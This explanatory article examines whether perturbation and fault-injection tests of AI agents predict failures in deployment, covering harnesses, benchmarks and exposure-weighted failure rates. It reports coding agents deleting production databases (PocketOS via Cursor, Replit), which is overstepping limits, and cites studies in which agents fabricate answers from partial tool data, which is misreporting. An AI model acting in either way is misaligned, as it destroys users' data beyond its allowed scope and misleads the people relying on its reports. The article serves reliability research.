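# Whether laboratory perturbation tests predict agent failures in real deployment

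## Agents, perturbation tests and field failures

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call, reads the results and repeats this until it stops. Companies use agents to deal with customers, write and repair software, prepare requests for insurance approval and resolve server incidents. An agent that works well in a demonstration may still fail when a tool is slow, a database starts returning dates in another format, or a customer phrases a request oddly. Some developers therefore deliberately change an agent's instructions, tools or environment before release and count how often it then fails. Each such change is called a perturbation. It is much less settled whether these counts predict what will go wrong once the agent does real work.

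### One run of an agent

An airline might use an agent to handle customer service. A customer writes that she is booked from Boston to Denver on Friday and would like to leave after 11 a.m. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, combines her message with the airline's rules and a list of tools (look up a reservation, search flights, change a booking) and sends all of it to the model as text. The model can respond with a message for the customer or a request to run a tool. It first requests a lookup, which the harness runs, adding the result to the end of the text and sending the longer text back to the model. The model's next response requests a flight search, and the one after that requests a change to the booking. The run ends when the model responds with only a message for the customer ("You are now on the 11:40").

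Coding agents work the same way. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a user's request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model first requests a shell command that prints the file. The harness runs the command and appends the output to the model's input, and the loop repeats until the model writes a closing message. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Because the accumulated text can exceed the model's context window, Codex replaces it with a shorter version when it passes a set length. The model's input at step 200 therefore depends on how the harness handled the earlier text.

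That is one reason to treat the harness as part of the agent. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines it by four elements: the loop itself, the interface to the tools, the management of what enters and leaves the model's input, and controls such as limits and checks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the practical point that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the harness and the model together. A test result for a model in one harness need not hold for the same model in another. (An evaluation harness, confusingly, is different software: it sets the tasks, runs them and grades them.)

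The harness or the evaluation software usually records the messages, tool calls and results in a run. This record, called the trace or trajectory, has to be distinguished from the outcome, which is the state the run leaves behind. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent reports at the end of its trace that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader that read only the last message would pass the agent even if it had booked nothing.

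### The same run with a timeout

To test the airline's agent, a tester first runs the task many times without faults, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Then the tester runs it again with the flight search timing out. Deliberately making a component malfunction is called fault injection, and engineers used it on ordinary software long before agents existed. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faults in the communication between agents, gives the usual reason for injecting faults: many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for on a live system.

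*ReliabilityBench* (2026) injects faults through a wrapper between the agent and each tool, which takes only a few lines of code and requires no other changes to the agent. At every call, the wrapper draws a random number to decide whether to pass the call through, return an error message instead of a result, or run the tool and alter its response.

The tester then compares success rates. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a ratio with a ceiling of 1:

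$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_{0}},\ 1\right)$$

where Acc₀ is the share of tasks the agent completes under clean conditions and Acc_fault the share it completes with faults. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the airline's agent completes 80 of 100 clean trials and 72 of 100 with timeouts. Its score is 0.9. An agent that fell from 40 to 36 would also score 0.9, and would fail 64 customers in a hundred where the first fails 28. The ratio is meant to separate sensitivity to faults from general competence, and it does, but anyone who wants to know how many runs will fail has to go back to the two rates behind it.

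Two test suites with the same nominal fault rate can expose agents to very different numbers of faults, depending on how the fault injector works. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies its fault probability at each eligible tool step, so longer tasks encounter more faults. At a probability of 0.2, a task with two such steps has a 36% chance of at least one fault, and a task with ten has an 89% chance. Rabanser and colleagues also set a fault probability of 0.2 per call, but in their pseudocode the wrapper makes up to three recovery attempts before the agent gets an error, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail about one time in ten, so the agent gets an error on about 2% of calls, and a run of ten calls has roughly a one-in-five chance of containing a fault that the agent has to handle.

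The same pseudocode has a subtler gap, because the wrapper returns a timeout without running the tool. This hardly matters for a flight search. But a real timeout on a booking change can arrive after the airline's database has already made the change, and an agent that simply tries again may then change the booking twice. An agent could handle the wrapper's timeouts perfectly on every trial without ever being tested on this case.

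The final verdict also doesn't show whether the agent had a chance to notice the fault. Suppose the injected fault is a false departure time. A later tool call may return the true time before the agent acts, or only afterwards, or no later call may return it at all. *SSCBench* (2026) is built around the observation that two runs can contain the same fault and end in the same result even though the agent could have noticed the error in only one of them. A failure in the other run is weak evidence about the agent's ability to recover, because the agent had no information it could have used to correct the error.

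### Three families of perturbation

Rabanser and colleagues sort their perturbations into three families. The first is tool faults, which include timeouts, server errors, refused connections, and truncated or malformed responses. A robust agent retries, or turns to another source and mentions the gap in its answer. A brittle agent may read the error as "no results found", give up, or invent the content it failed to fetch. Most of these faults give a visible sign, but *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* includes a separate setting for silent faults, in which a wrong but plausible output replaces a correct one without any error message.

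The second family of tests changes how the environment presents information but not what the information means. The airline tests of Rabanser and colleagues rename the field "flight_number" to "flightNumber", change a departure time from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM, put "confirmed" in capitals, and wrap the whole response in an extra layer of structure. An agent that succeeds before these changes but fails after them was relying on the original format.

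The third consists of rewordings of the instruction. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" mean the same thing, and a customer should not have to find the phrasing that works. Rabanser and colleagues told GPT-4o, a language model, to write five versions of each task's instruction as real users might, with typos, abbreviations and stray asides, while keeping all the original information.

In the second and third families, the right answer stays the same, so the tester can reuse the original task and grader and needs only the new wording or format. That makes these tests easy to produce in large numbers. But they depend on the new version keeping the original meaning. A paraphrase that drops the date of travel, for example, will produce failures caused by the paraphrase rather than the agent.

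Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that most scores for tool faults and environment changes were near the maximum, while scores for rewordings differed more between models. The high scores for tool faults don't establish that deployed agents can handle faulty tools, because the wrapper's own retries kept most of the faults from reaching the agents. Rabanser and colleagues also say that their perturbations cover only a limited part of what agents meet in deployment, leaving out database migrations, new API versions and changing document layouts.

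### What counts as a field failure

A field failure occurs when an agent in real use does not deliver what it should. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to that event, and a fault as the judged or supposed cause of the error. Many errors never reach the user. The paper also includes failures in which the system does exactly what its specification requires but the specification is inadequate, which is relevant to agents whose specification may be two sentences typed by a customer.

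For agents, it helps to distinguish the cause of a failure from the first visible error in the trace or the agent's behaviour, and from the consequence for whoever depended on the agent, because these can be far removed from one another. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, its coding agent, so that the harness would clear the model's older reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the harness kept clearing it on every later turn. Willison (2026), quoting the company's postmortem, highlights this as one of three separate problems that had degraded the product and notes that the models themselves did not cause them. The cause here was a few lines of code in the harness, the visible error was an agent that seemed forgetful and repeated itself, and the consequence was worse help for people trying to get their programs to work. Someone who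 saw only the conversations could easily have blamed a weak model.

The causes of PocketOS's data loss a month later are harder to separate. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. According to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), an agent in the coding tool Cursor met a credential mismatch during a routine task in the company's staging environment, the copy where developers try things out. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider. This erased the live database and its volume-level backups, and the company spent some 30 hours in crisis. The mismatch triggered the incident and the decision to delete was the agent's error, but neither would have cost PocketOS its data without weaknesses in the surrounding systems. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a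 startup's database* (2026) reports that Crane, of PocketOS, put more weight on those weaknesses: Railway's interface accepted the deletion without confirmation, the backups sat on the same volume as the data, and the access tokens worked across environments.

A tester could easily inject a credential error. But the agent has nothing to destroy unless the test environment also contains a token with excessive permissions and something valuable within its reach. Without these, the tester will record the same bad decision as an ordinary failed task, or even as a pass.

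Researchers who trace failures back to their origin must decide which step to blame. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a counterfactual rule that blames the earliest error whose correction would have rescued the run. The failure may not become visible until much later. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) instead has a language-model judge look for the first point where the run departs from what an ideal agent would have done. It also treats a broken environment, a bad tool or a dropped instruction as a fault outside the model, even if the agent then recovered clumsily. The two rules can disagree, since a first departure can be harmless. The counterfactual rule also selects the cause from the agents' own steps, so it would have been hard to apply to the Claude Code bug, whose cause was in the harness.

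### A good test and an uninformative one

Anthropic tested Claude Code, but it acknowledged in its postmortem that neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product at first reproduced the problems users reported. InfoQ (2026) gives three reasons. Staff were running different builds from the public, the clearing bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the evaluation suite was too narrow to detect a 3% fall in quality from a change to the instructions. Even a suite with clean baselines, repeated trials and careful graders could still miss the clearing bug if it never left a session idle for an hour.

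The people who design tests also know little about conditions in the field. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed the builders of 86 deployed or pilot systems between April and November 2025 and interviewed 20 teams. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a human intervened, a check that automated tests usually lack. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons on live traffic. Agents have become more capable since, and these shares may well have changed.

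Rabanser and colleagues are more hopeful. They review three well-known incidents, including the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding assistant, and conclude that their measures could have exposed each weakness before release. But they reached this conclusion after the failures were known, and they did not run their tests on the three products. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Rabanser's, warn in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that benchmark performance may not predict real-world usefulness.

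Suppose the airline's timeout test has no flaws, and repeating it would always show the same fall from 80 to 72 completed trials. The airline has then reliably measured how well its agent handles those timeouts at that rate, but it may still know very little about what will go wrong for its customers next month.

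## Stating what the test is supposed to predict

If the airline reports that its timeout test "predicts real failures", it could mean any of five things. Each needs its own evidence, and the same test can do well on one and badly on another.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| This failure can happen | One real run in which the same condition led to the same failure | Proof that the condition cannot reach the deployed agent, or that the test setup itself caused the failure |
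| These are the main causes | A representative sample of real failures, labelled by cause, with the predicted causes at the top | A sample of that kind in which most failures have other causes |
| Agent A will fail less often than agent B | A lower failure rate for A when both handle comparable real tasks | An equal or higher rate for A |
| Failures will occur at this rate | An observed rate inside the range the tester wrote down beforehand | An observed rate outside that range |
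| This change will reduce failures | Fewer failures on live tasks assigned at random to the changed agent | No difference, or more failures |

The claim that a failure can happen is the easiest to support and the hardest to refute, since a month of logs without a double booking doesn't show that double bookings are impossible. A claim about how often a failure happens requires much more, including a margin of error. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented company that will accept a customer-support model only if serious failures affect fewer than 2.5% of conversations. The tests estimate the rate at 1.8%, but the upper 95% confidence bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support accepting the model.

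Predictive validity is the degree to which test results agree with outcomes observed later or elsewhere. It is a property of each claim drawn from a test, not of the test suite as a whole. Suppose three agents fail 2%, 4% and 6% of laboratory tasks and 10%, 20% and 30% of real ones. The suite ranks them perfectly but understates every failure rate by a factor of five. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) defines predictive validity more narrowly, as the correlation between an agent's rank on the test and its rank on data outside the test. In a competition the paper cites, this correlation was 0.69 on one track and −0.13 on the other. That definition suits comparisons between agents but does not cover failure rates or causes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes the general point that each inference from a score needs its own stated conditions of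 validity. According to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), researchers rarely validate benchmarks against the deployment outcomes those benchmarks are assumed to represent.

### Exposure

Zhao separates two reasons for testing. Debug testing looks for failures so that engineers can repair their causes, and it deliberately favours hard or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing treats the system as if it were already in use and asks how often it will fail there. Zhao compares them to driving practice, where the instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and the driving examination. Most perturbation suites resemble the practice. To get from their results to a failure rate, one also has to know the exposure, meaning how often agents in real use meet each condition:

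$$F = \sum_k p_k f_k, \qquad \sum_k p_k = 1$$

Here F is the share of real tasks that fail, p_k is the share of real tasks that meet condition k, and f_k is the chance that the agent fails such a task. The formula is the law of total probability. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars, with driving scenarios as the conditions. *STADS* (2018) describes an earlier use of the idea, in which software testers divided a program's possible inputs into regions and gave each region its own probability of revealing an error.

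The sum is correct only if every task falls under exactly one condition, so one of the conditions has to be "nothing the suite tests". This condition includes ordinary tasks, where nothing unusual happens, and tasks that go wrong in ways nobody thought to inject.

A laboratory test estimates f_k for the conditions it includes, but it doesn't estimate any p_k, because the tester decides how often each condition occurs. Partial responses make up 5% of injected faults in the mix that Rabanser and colleagues use and 20% in the medium setting of *ReliabilityBench*. Neither mix comes with counts from deployed agents. *ReliabilityBench* nevertheless advises readers to expect 70–80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. Without data on how often each condition occurs in deployment, that prediction could hold for one company and be far off for another.

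*State of AI Engineering*, a report by the monitoring company Datadog, gives some exposure figures, drawn from the records of more than a thousand customers. In February 2026, 5% of these customers' language-model calls returned an error, and 60% of those errors came from rate limits, the caps that providers put on requests in a given period, so rate limits affected 3% of all calls. In March, 2% of calls failed, and rate limits caused almost a third of those failures. Exposure to rate limits had fallen by more than three quarters in a month, to under 0.7% of all calls.

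These figures are shares of calls, but the formula uses shares of tasks. If errors occurred independently across calls, a task with 20 calls would have had about a 46% chance of at least one error in February and about a 12% chance in March. But rate-limit errors tend to come in bursts, when many agents are busy at once, so fewer tasks will have an error and those that do will have several. A company that wants p_k has to count tasks in its own records.

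### A worked example

All the figures here are invented. The airline's agent handles 10,000 tasks in a month. Some run into a rate limit, and some begin with a vague instruction such as "sort out my Friday flight".

| Condition | Tasks | Chance of failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | 100 (1%) | 40% | 40 |
| Vague instruction | 2,000 (20%) | 10% | 200 |
| Nothing the suite tests | 7,900 (79%) | 2% | 158 |
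| All tasks | 10,000 | 3.98% | 398 |

The rate limit looks four times as dangerous as the vague instruction in the laboratory, but it accounts for only a fifth as many failures in deployment. Making the agent immune to rate limits would reduce the month's total from 398 failures to about 360, while halving the failures on vague instructions would reduce it to 298.

Zhao illustrates the same effect with a classic study of IBM software, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, compared with 0.2 for removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

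The third row of the table is as open to doubt as the other two. If the agent failed 5% of the tasks in that row instead of 2%, there would be 395 failures, more than in both tested conditions combined, and the suite's results would not change. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one of the main limitations of current evaluation is that testing before deployment cannot anticipate all future failure modes.

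Exposure can also change which agent looks better. Suppose a rival agent fails only 10% of rate-limited tasks but 13% of vague ones, and matches the first agent on everything else. In a suite with equal numbers of both conditions, the first agent would fail 25% of tasks and the rival 11.5%. But at the airline, the rival would cause 428 failures and the first agent 398. The rival would still be the better choice for a company with many rate limits and few vague customers.

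This is why Zhao calls reliability a property of the user as well as the model. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for the user by defining reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile, which is the full set of p_k. Zhao reports that in the paper's experiments GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of the two.

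### Where the simple sum goes wrong

The table assumes that no task is both vague and rate-limited. If 20 tasks were both, they would need their own row, and nobody could calculate its failure rate from the other two. If the two problems acted independently, the agent would fail 46% of these tasks (1 − 0.6 × 0.9). But an agent that has already used many calls to work out what the customer wants may have few left for retries, and might fail 90%. For 20 tasks the difference is about nine failures, which the airline can ignore. But if vague requests lead to longer runs and longer runs hit more rate limits, a large share of the 100 rate-limited tasks will also be vague, and the difference will be too big to ignore. Measuring every combination is impractical, since the seven fault types of Rabanser and colleagues alone give 128, counting the one with no fault. The tester needs field data to know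 which combinations occur.

The laboratory values of f_k also have problems. *ReliabilityBench* reports that rate limits were the most damaging fault type it tested, with 93.75% success compared with 98.75% for timeouts. But with 80 runs of each, that is five failures compared with one, and chance could easily produce that gap. A single label can also cover faults with very different effects. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that tools returning partial data led agents to invent answers in up to 38% of cases, while tools that refused outright mostly led to failures the agents admitted. "Tool fault" would therefore be too broad a condition for estimating either a rate or harm. *AgentPerturb* (2026), which disturbed professional office tasks and tasks across software applications, found that the dominant weaknesses varied between task environments, so an f_k measured on one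 set of tasks may not hold for another.

Some failures under a perturbation would have happened without it, which is why *Drift-Bench* (2026) runs each task with its original instruction as well as with a faulty one. If g_k is the chance of failure on the same tasks with the condition removed, the share of all tasks that fail because of the condition is

$$p_k\,(f_k - g_k)$$

Suppose customers write vaguely mainly when their trips are complicated, and the agent would fail 9% of those tasks even if the instructions were perfectly clear. All 200 failures in the table still belong in a forecast of the failure rate, but vagueness causes only 20 of them, so teaching the agent to ask clarifying questions would prevent at most about that many. The 2% failure rate on the remaining tasks can't be used as g_k, because those tasks are easier. If f_k and g_k are equal, the test has not revealed a weakness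 specific to the perturbation, however many failures it recorded.

Users also change their behaviour in response to the agent. Suppose the airline improves its agent so that it fails only 5% of vague requests. Customers notice that they no longer have to spell everything out, and the share of vague requests doubles to 40%. The agent now fails 5% of 4,000 vague requests, which is 200 failures, the same as before. The monthly count for that condition would therefore miss an improvement that a repeat of the laboratory test would show. The month's total falls from 398 to 358 because 2,000 tasks have moved out of the table's third row, but the airline would have forecast 298 from the old exposure figures. The agent's own behaviour can change exposure too. Datadog describes how retries after a rate limit add to the load and can turn a brief shortage into a lasting one. An agent that retries often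 may do well in a test where faults arrive at a fixed rate, but cause more faults in production.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical definition of reliability does not yet transfer directly to agents, though they want the field to work towards exposure models for them. An agent may meet web pages, tools and requests that nobody listed at design time, so there is no fixed distribution of demands from which to calculate a failure rate. What counts as a failure is also unsettled. This seems a valid objection to a single reliability figure for "the agent", but it is weaker for an airline that wants to predict failures with its own customers next month, because the airline can sample and label last month's tasks. Zhao proposes dating each profile, attaching a range to each share and redoing the estimate when use changes. Zhao concedes, however, that the framework is untested as a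 whole and that agents need further modelling of tools, permissions and human intervention.

### Tests that need no rate

A test can be worth running even if nobody knows p_k. The most common example is the regression check, in which developers rerun the same suite on each new version to see whether something that used to work has broken. If the airline's agent completed 72 of 100 timeout trials last week and completes 50 today, someone should find out why before release, regardless of what share of customers encounter timeouts. The check needs stable tasks and enough repeats to distinguish a real drop from chance, and it can't detect failures under conditions the suite doesn't cover.

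A perturbation suite also has an advantage for rare conditions, because ordinary use supplies so few examples of them. Out of 1,000 real tasks drawn at random, about ten would meet the airline's rate limit, while a suite that divides 1,000 runs evenly among ten conditions would include 100 that do. Vague instructions are more common, so the random draw would have 200 examples and the suite only 100. Zhao and colleagues derive a general rule for a fault confined to one of n conditions. An evenly divided suite is better at finding the fault when that condition makes up far less than 1/n of real use, and random sampling is better when it makes up far more.

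Frequency is a poor guide to the importance of a rare but severe failure. Suppose one task in 10,000 gives the agent an opportunity to delete live reservations, and it does so 5% of the time. At the airline's volume, that is an average of one deletion every 20 months, so a year without one would be weak evidence that the agent is safe. But if a deletion costs $1 million, the expected loss is $5 per task handled, compared with 40 cents per task for the failures on vague instructions, which cost $20 each. A test showing that the agent will delete the data when given the chance is enough to justify taking away the permission, even without an estimate of how often the chance arises.

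Attackers are a harder case still, because they choose their inputs in response to the defences they find. A condition that ordinary customers almost never create can become common once someone discovers that the agent fails under it, so a low exposure figure from last month's traffic is weak evidence that the condition will stay rare.

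## What current test suites inject and what they find

A laboratory failure rate depends on what the suite injects, how long the fault lasts and what the scorer counts as a good response. Two suites that report results for "timeouts" can differ in all three.

### How an injector works

Many agents call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for tool requests and results. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built MCP-Injector, a wrapper that injects faults into these exchanges. It can return errors, alter responses, delay calls or leave them unanswered, and it logs every fault. If the airline's agent requested a flight search, for example, MCP-Injector could let the search run and then replace about a third of the words in the result with random values. The agent would receive the altered list as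 if it came from the airline and continue its task, and the tester would score what it did in the end.

The fault-free runs that serve as a baseline can vary a great deal. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and found that two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) removes part of this variation by recording every tool response in a clean run, then replaying the recording with exactly one response changed. Any call the agent didn't make in the clean run goes to the real tool. After a fix, a developer can repeat the same fault and see whether the failure disappears. The recording holds the tools constant but not the model, so Mazumder and Lia also set the model's sampling randomness to its minimum. When they repeated 36 scenarios, every verdict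 stayed the same.

### Noisy text, misleading tools and runtime errors

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) takes 199 requests from five existing benchmarks and applies 22 types of perturbation wherever they fit, which gives 3,522 perturbed samples. Each sample is a single turn in which the model gets a request and a list of tools and has to produce the right call. The paper tests OpenAI's o4-mini and 20 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

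| What changes | Types | Example | Typical fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 4 | Typos in the request, or a reworded tool description | Under 5 points |
| Choice of tools | 6 | A second tool with the same name but the wrong parameters | 10 to 20 points |
| Misleading tool metadata | 6 | A tool with "Budget" in its name whose description lists a higher cost | About 40 points |
| Runtime errors | 6 | The first call returns a message that it timed out | About 30 points |

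For o4-mini, accuracy fell from 70.9% on clean requests to about 38% with misleading metadata and 43% after runtime errors. Larger models were not clearly more robust. In the LoopTool model family, misleading metadata lowered accuracy by 43 points at 8 billion parameters and 51 points at 32 billion, each with a margin of error of about seven points.

Noisy wording had only a small effect, but the typos left nearly every fact that the tool call needed intact. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote them under instructions not to change numbers, dates, names or technical terms. The result therefore doesn't cover errors such as a customer mistyping a flight number.

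In the metadata tests, the user typically asks for the cheapest or quickest option, and the model must choose between two similar tools. Models often chose the one whose name suggested it was cheap, even though its description contradicted this. The largest drops in performance came from variants that also abbreviate the correct tool's name. In the printed example, a user wants the type of a gene mutation, and the list contains both "mutation_type.find" and "mut_type.find". Only the second counts as correct, but the request doesn't mention cost or speed, so picking the full name isn't obviously a mistake.

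The runtime-error score also depends heavily on which responses earn credit. The harness responds to the model's first call with a fixed error message and scores only what the model does next. It gives full credit for repeating the correct call and none for telling the user that the tool has failed. This is reasonable for a timeout, but less so for the one message of the six that says the credentials are invalid or expired, because in real use the same call with the same credentials would fail again. One model with 3 billion parameters failed 808 runtime-error samples. In 380 of these, it wrote a message instead of calling a tool, often suggesting that the user try again later.

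Zhou and colleagues then tried to remove the weakness through training. They took ToolRL, a published training method that rewards a model for correct tool calls, and replaced its clean examples with perturbed ones from every family except runtime errors. The new 3-billion-parameter model did about as well as the original on clean requests (64.3% compared with 63.8%) and better on perturbed ones (46.3% compared with 40.4%). Runtime errors lowered its score by 23.1 points, compared with 31.5 for the original, even though it had not been trained on them.

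Zhou and colleagues attribute this to greater persistence, which is consistent with the drop in responses without a tool call from 380 to about 240. But wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. The benchmark scores both kinds of failure the same, but an airline might prefer an agent that stops and reports a problem to one that makes more wrong calls on live bookings. Zhou and colleagues tried the recipe only on this small model, and they acknowledge that single-turn tests leave out both the clarifying questions that can rescue a longer conversation and the errors that build up in one.

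### What a bug report can establish

Zhou and colleagues call their benchmark production-grounded because they link every type to a published study or to an issue on GitHub, where users and developers publicly report software problems. During a revision, they reread every issue and replaced two that described something else. They acknowledge that four types have no exactly matching issue. These four include the two abbreviation variants, which produced the largest falls in the metadata tests.

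An issue is evidence that a failure can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because it doesn't include the number of tasks that ran without the failure. An average over the 22 types therefore depends on how many types of each kind the researchers listed, and would have changed if they had listed more runtime errors.

Some of the issues also describe a different failure from the one the benchmark injects. The issue behind the timeout test concerns LangChain, a framework for building agents, which set no time limit by default, so agents waited indefinitely for a slow tool. The benchmark sends the model a timeout message, which the agents in the issue never received. The issue behind the duplicate tool names concerns a harness that froze when two servers offered tools with the same name, while the benchmark measures whether a model chooses the right tool. The typo issue concerns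 a mistyped name that ended up in a tool call, the kind of typo GPT-4o mini was instructed to avoid.

Iannillo and colleagues collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers and used GPT-4o to sort them by type of failure and how long it lasted. Of these threads, 13,824 described a failure clearly enough to use. Explicit error messages made up 71% of this group, wrong or invalid outputs 19%, and delays or missing responses 10%. MCP-Injector draws its faults in the same proportions, which is what "realistic" means in the paper's title.

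Iannillo and colleagues note that these proportions are shares of reports, not rates of failure in operation. In 91% of the reports the failure was permanent, meaning that it recurred until someone fixed the cause, and in fewer than 1% it was transient. People rarely open an issue about a fault that has gone away by the time they investigate. Rate limits, which are usually temporary, caused a large share of the errors in Datadog's live records. Those records cover calls to language models rather than tools, so the comparison is loose, but it gives a reason to doubt that nine in ten tool faults in real use are permanent.

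### How long the fault lasts

Iannillo and colleagues ran 25 tasks with three agent frameworks and two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, for a total of 1,350 runs including repeats and fault-free controls. Faults cut the average task score, which another language model assigned, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, although the results are too uncertain to rule out a modest advantage.

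Much of this fall comes from how the injector applies permanent faults. It draws a fault at the first tool call of a run, and a permanent fault then affects every later call to every tool. In most of the faulted runs, the agent therefore never had a fully working tool, and a larger model can do little about that. The scores are also sometimes hard to interpret. One agent scored 0 after telling the user that it couldn't reach the map search and offering to try another approach, while another scored 9.3 after converting units from memory without calling any tool. The experiment measures what agents do when their tools are broken for a whole task, but it doesn't estimate how much tool faults lower the scores of agents whose tools mostly work.

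Kraishan tested faults that occur once, after which later calls behave normally. After a timeout, a renamed parameter or a corrupted value, agents reached their usual end state about as often as two fault-free runs agree with each other. Only removing a tool clearly lowered the rate, from 63.3% to 39.9%. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* includes both temporary and persistent faults. Its agents answered correctly in 60% of runs with a timeout, which a retry cleared half the time, but in only 6.6% of runs where the operating system persistently denied access to a file. A failure rate for "tool faults" is therefore hard to apply to a deployed agent unless both the test suite and the company's logs record how long each fault lasted.

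### Visible errors and silent ones

Agents notice faults much more often when they come with an error message. In Kraishan's trials, agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool returned an explicit error and 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value. Even 58.8% overstates their ability to detect faults, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of clean runs. Models that reason at length before responding noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their standard counterparts, and telling agents to check every result made no difference.

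Mazumder and Lia found the same pattern in 120 scenarios covering 12 fault types. They tested five configurations of four models, which passed between 77 and 105 scenarios each. Four of the five configurations passed at least 39 of the 40 scenarios with timeouts, server errors, refusals or renamed fields. On the 40 scenarios with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data, the best configuration passed 29 and the worst 13. In one of these, the task was to find India's current population, and three configurations presented the 2011 census figure as current, although the tool's response included the year. With automatic retries, the weakest agent's passes rose from 3 to 10 out of 10 on timeouts but fell from 4 to 3 on stale data.

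The near-perfect results on visible errors seem to contradict the 30-point fall that Zhou and colleagues report, but both the models and the scoring differ. An agent that honestly reports a timeout passes in AgentCheck and fails in AgentRobustBench. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* counts correct answers, honest failures and fabrications separately. In one of its runs, a truncated read returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The overall rate of fabrication with partial data was 38%. If anything, this is too low for agents that actually received incomplete data, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired.

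The case for realism differs from suite to suite. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* uses a real file system, real databases and a local web server, so some of its errors are genuine, but the researchers still decided which errors to include and how often. Mazumder and Lia adapted 56 scenarios from two earlier benchmarks and wrote the other 64 themselves. The 64 include every scenario with silent data faults, so they advise readers to treat their finding about those faults as a hypothesis. Results from three suites with different tasks agree, which makes the finding more than a hypothesis, at least for laboratory behaviour. None of the three suites shows how often deployed agents receive such data. An agent that fails on silently faulty data may also have had no way to notice the fault, a possibility that *SSCBench* examines.

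### Altered requests and instructions

*ReliabilityBench* combines tool faults with changes to the request. It has 20 tasks in simulated scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping systems, and its 1,280 runs used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Under the stronger changes, which add irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections in the middle of the request, Gemini's successes fell from 155 of 160 runs to 141, a larger drop than typos caused in AgentRobustBench. Under the same changes, a simple agent loop succeeded in 72 of 80 runs, and one that reflects on its failures succeeded in 69. *ReliabilityBench* concludes that the simple loop is more robust, but chance could easily account for a difference of three runs.

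The term "production-like" in the paper's title is based on the author's judgement. A column headed "realistic source" lists a plausible origin for each fault, such as a load balancer for a dropped connection, but doesn't show how often the fault occurs in production. The paper acknowledges that its tasks lack the external services, authentication and live data of production systems.

*AgentPerturb* uses much longer tasks and newer models. It takes 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which requires agents to work across several software applications. Each perturbation removes something the agent needs, adds something irrelevant or introduces an error. It does this to the user's request, the written procedure, the earlier conversation or the description of the tools, which makes 12 combinations. If the task can't be completed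 without the removed information, the agent can still succeed by asking a simulated user for it.

All ten models did worse. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on the office tasks and from 25.0 to 18.4 on the software tasks. On the office tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the best clean score, fell from 88 to 47. The smaller differences are less certain, because each model attempted each clean task only once. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on Toolathlon, for example, fell by 4.3 points, and a single task there is worth four. The researchers also used only the 25 of 79 Toolathlon tasks for which they could finish every run within their computing budget, which may have favoured shorter tasks.

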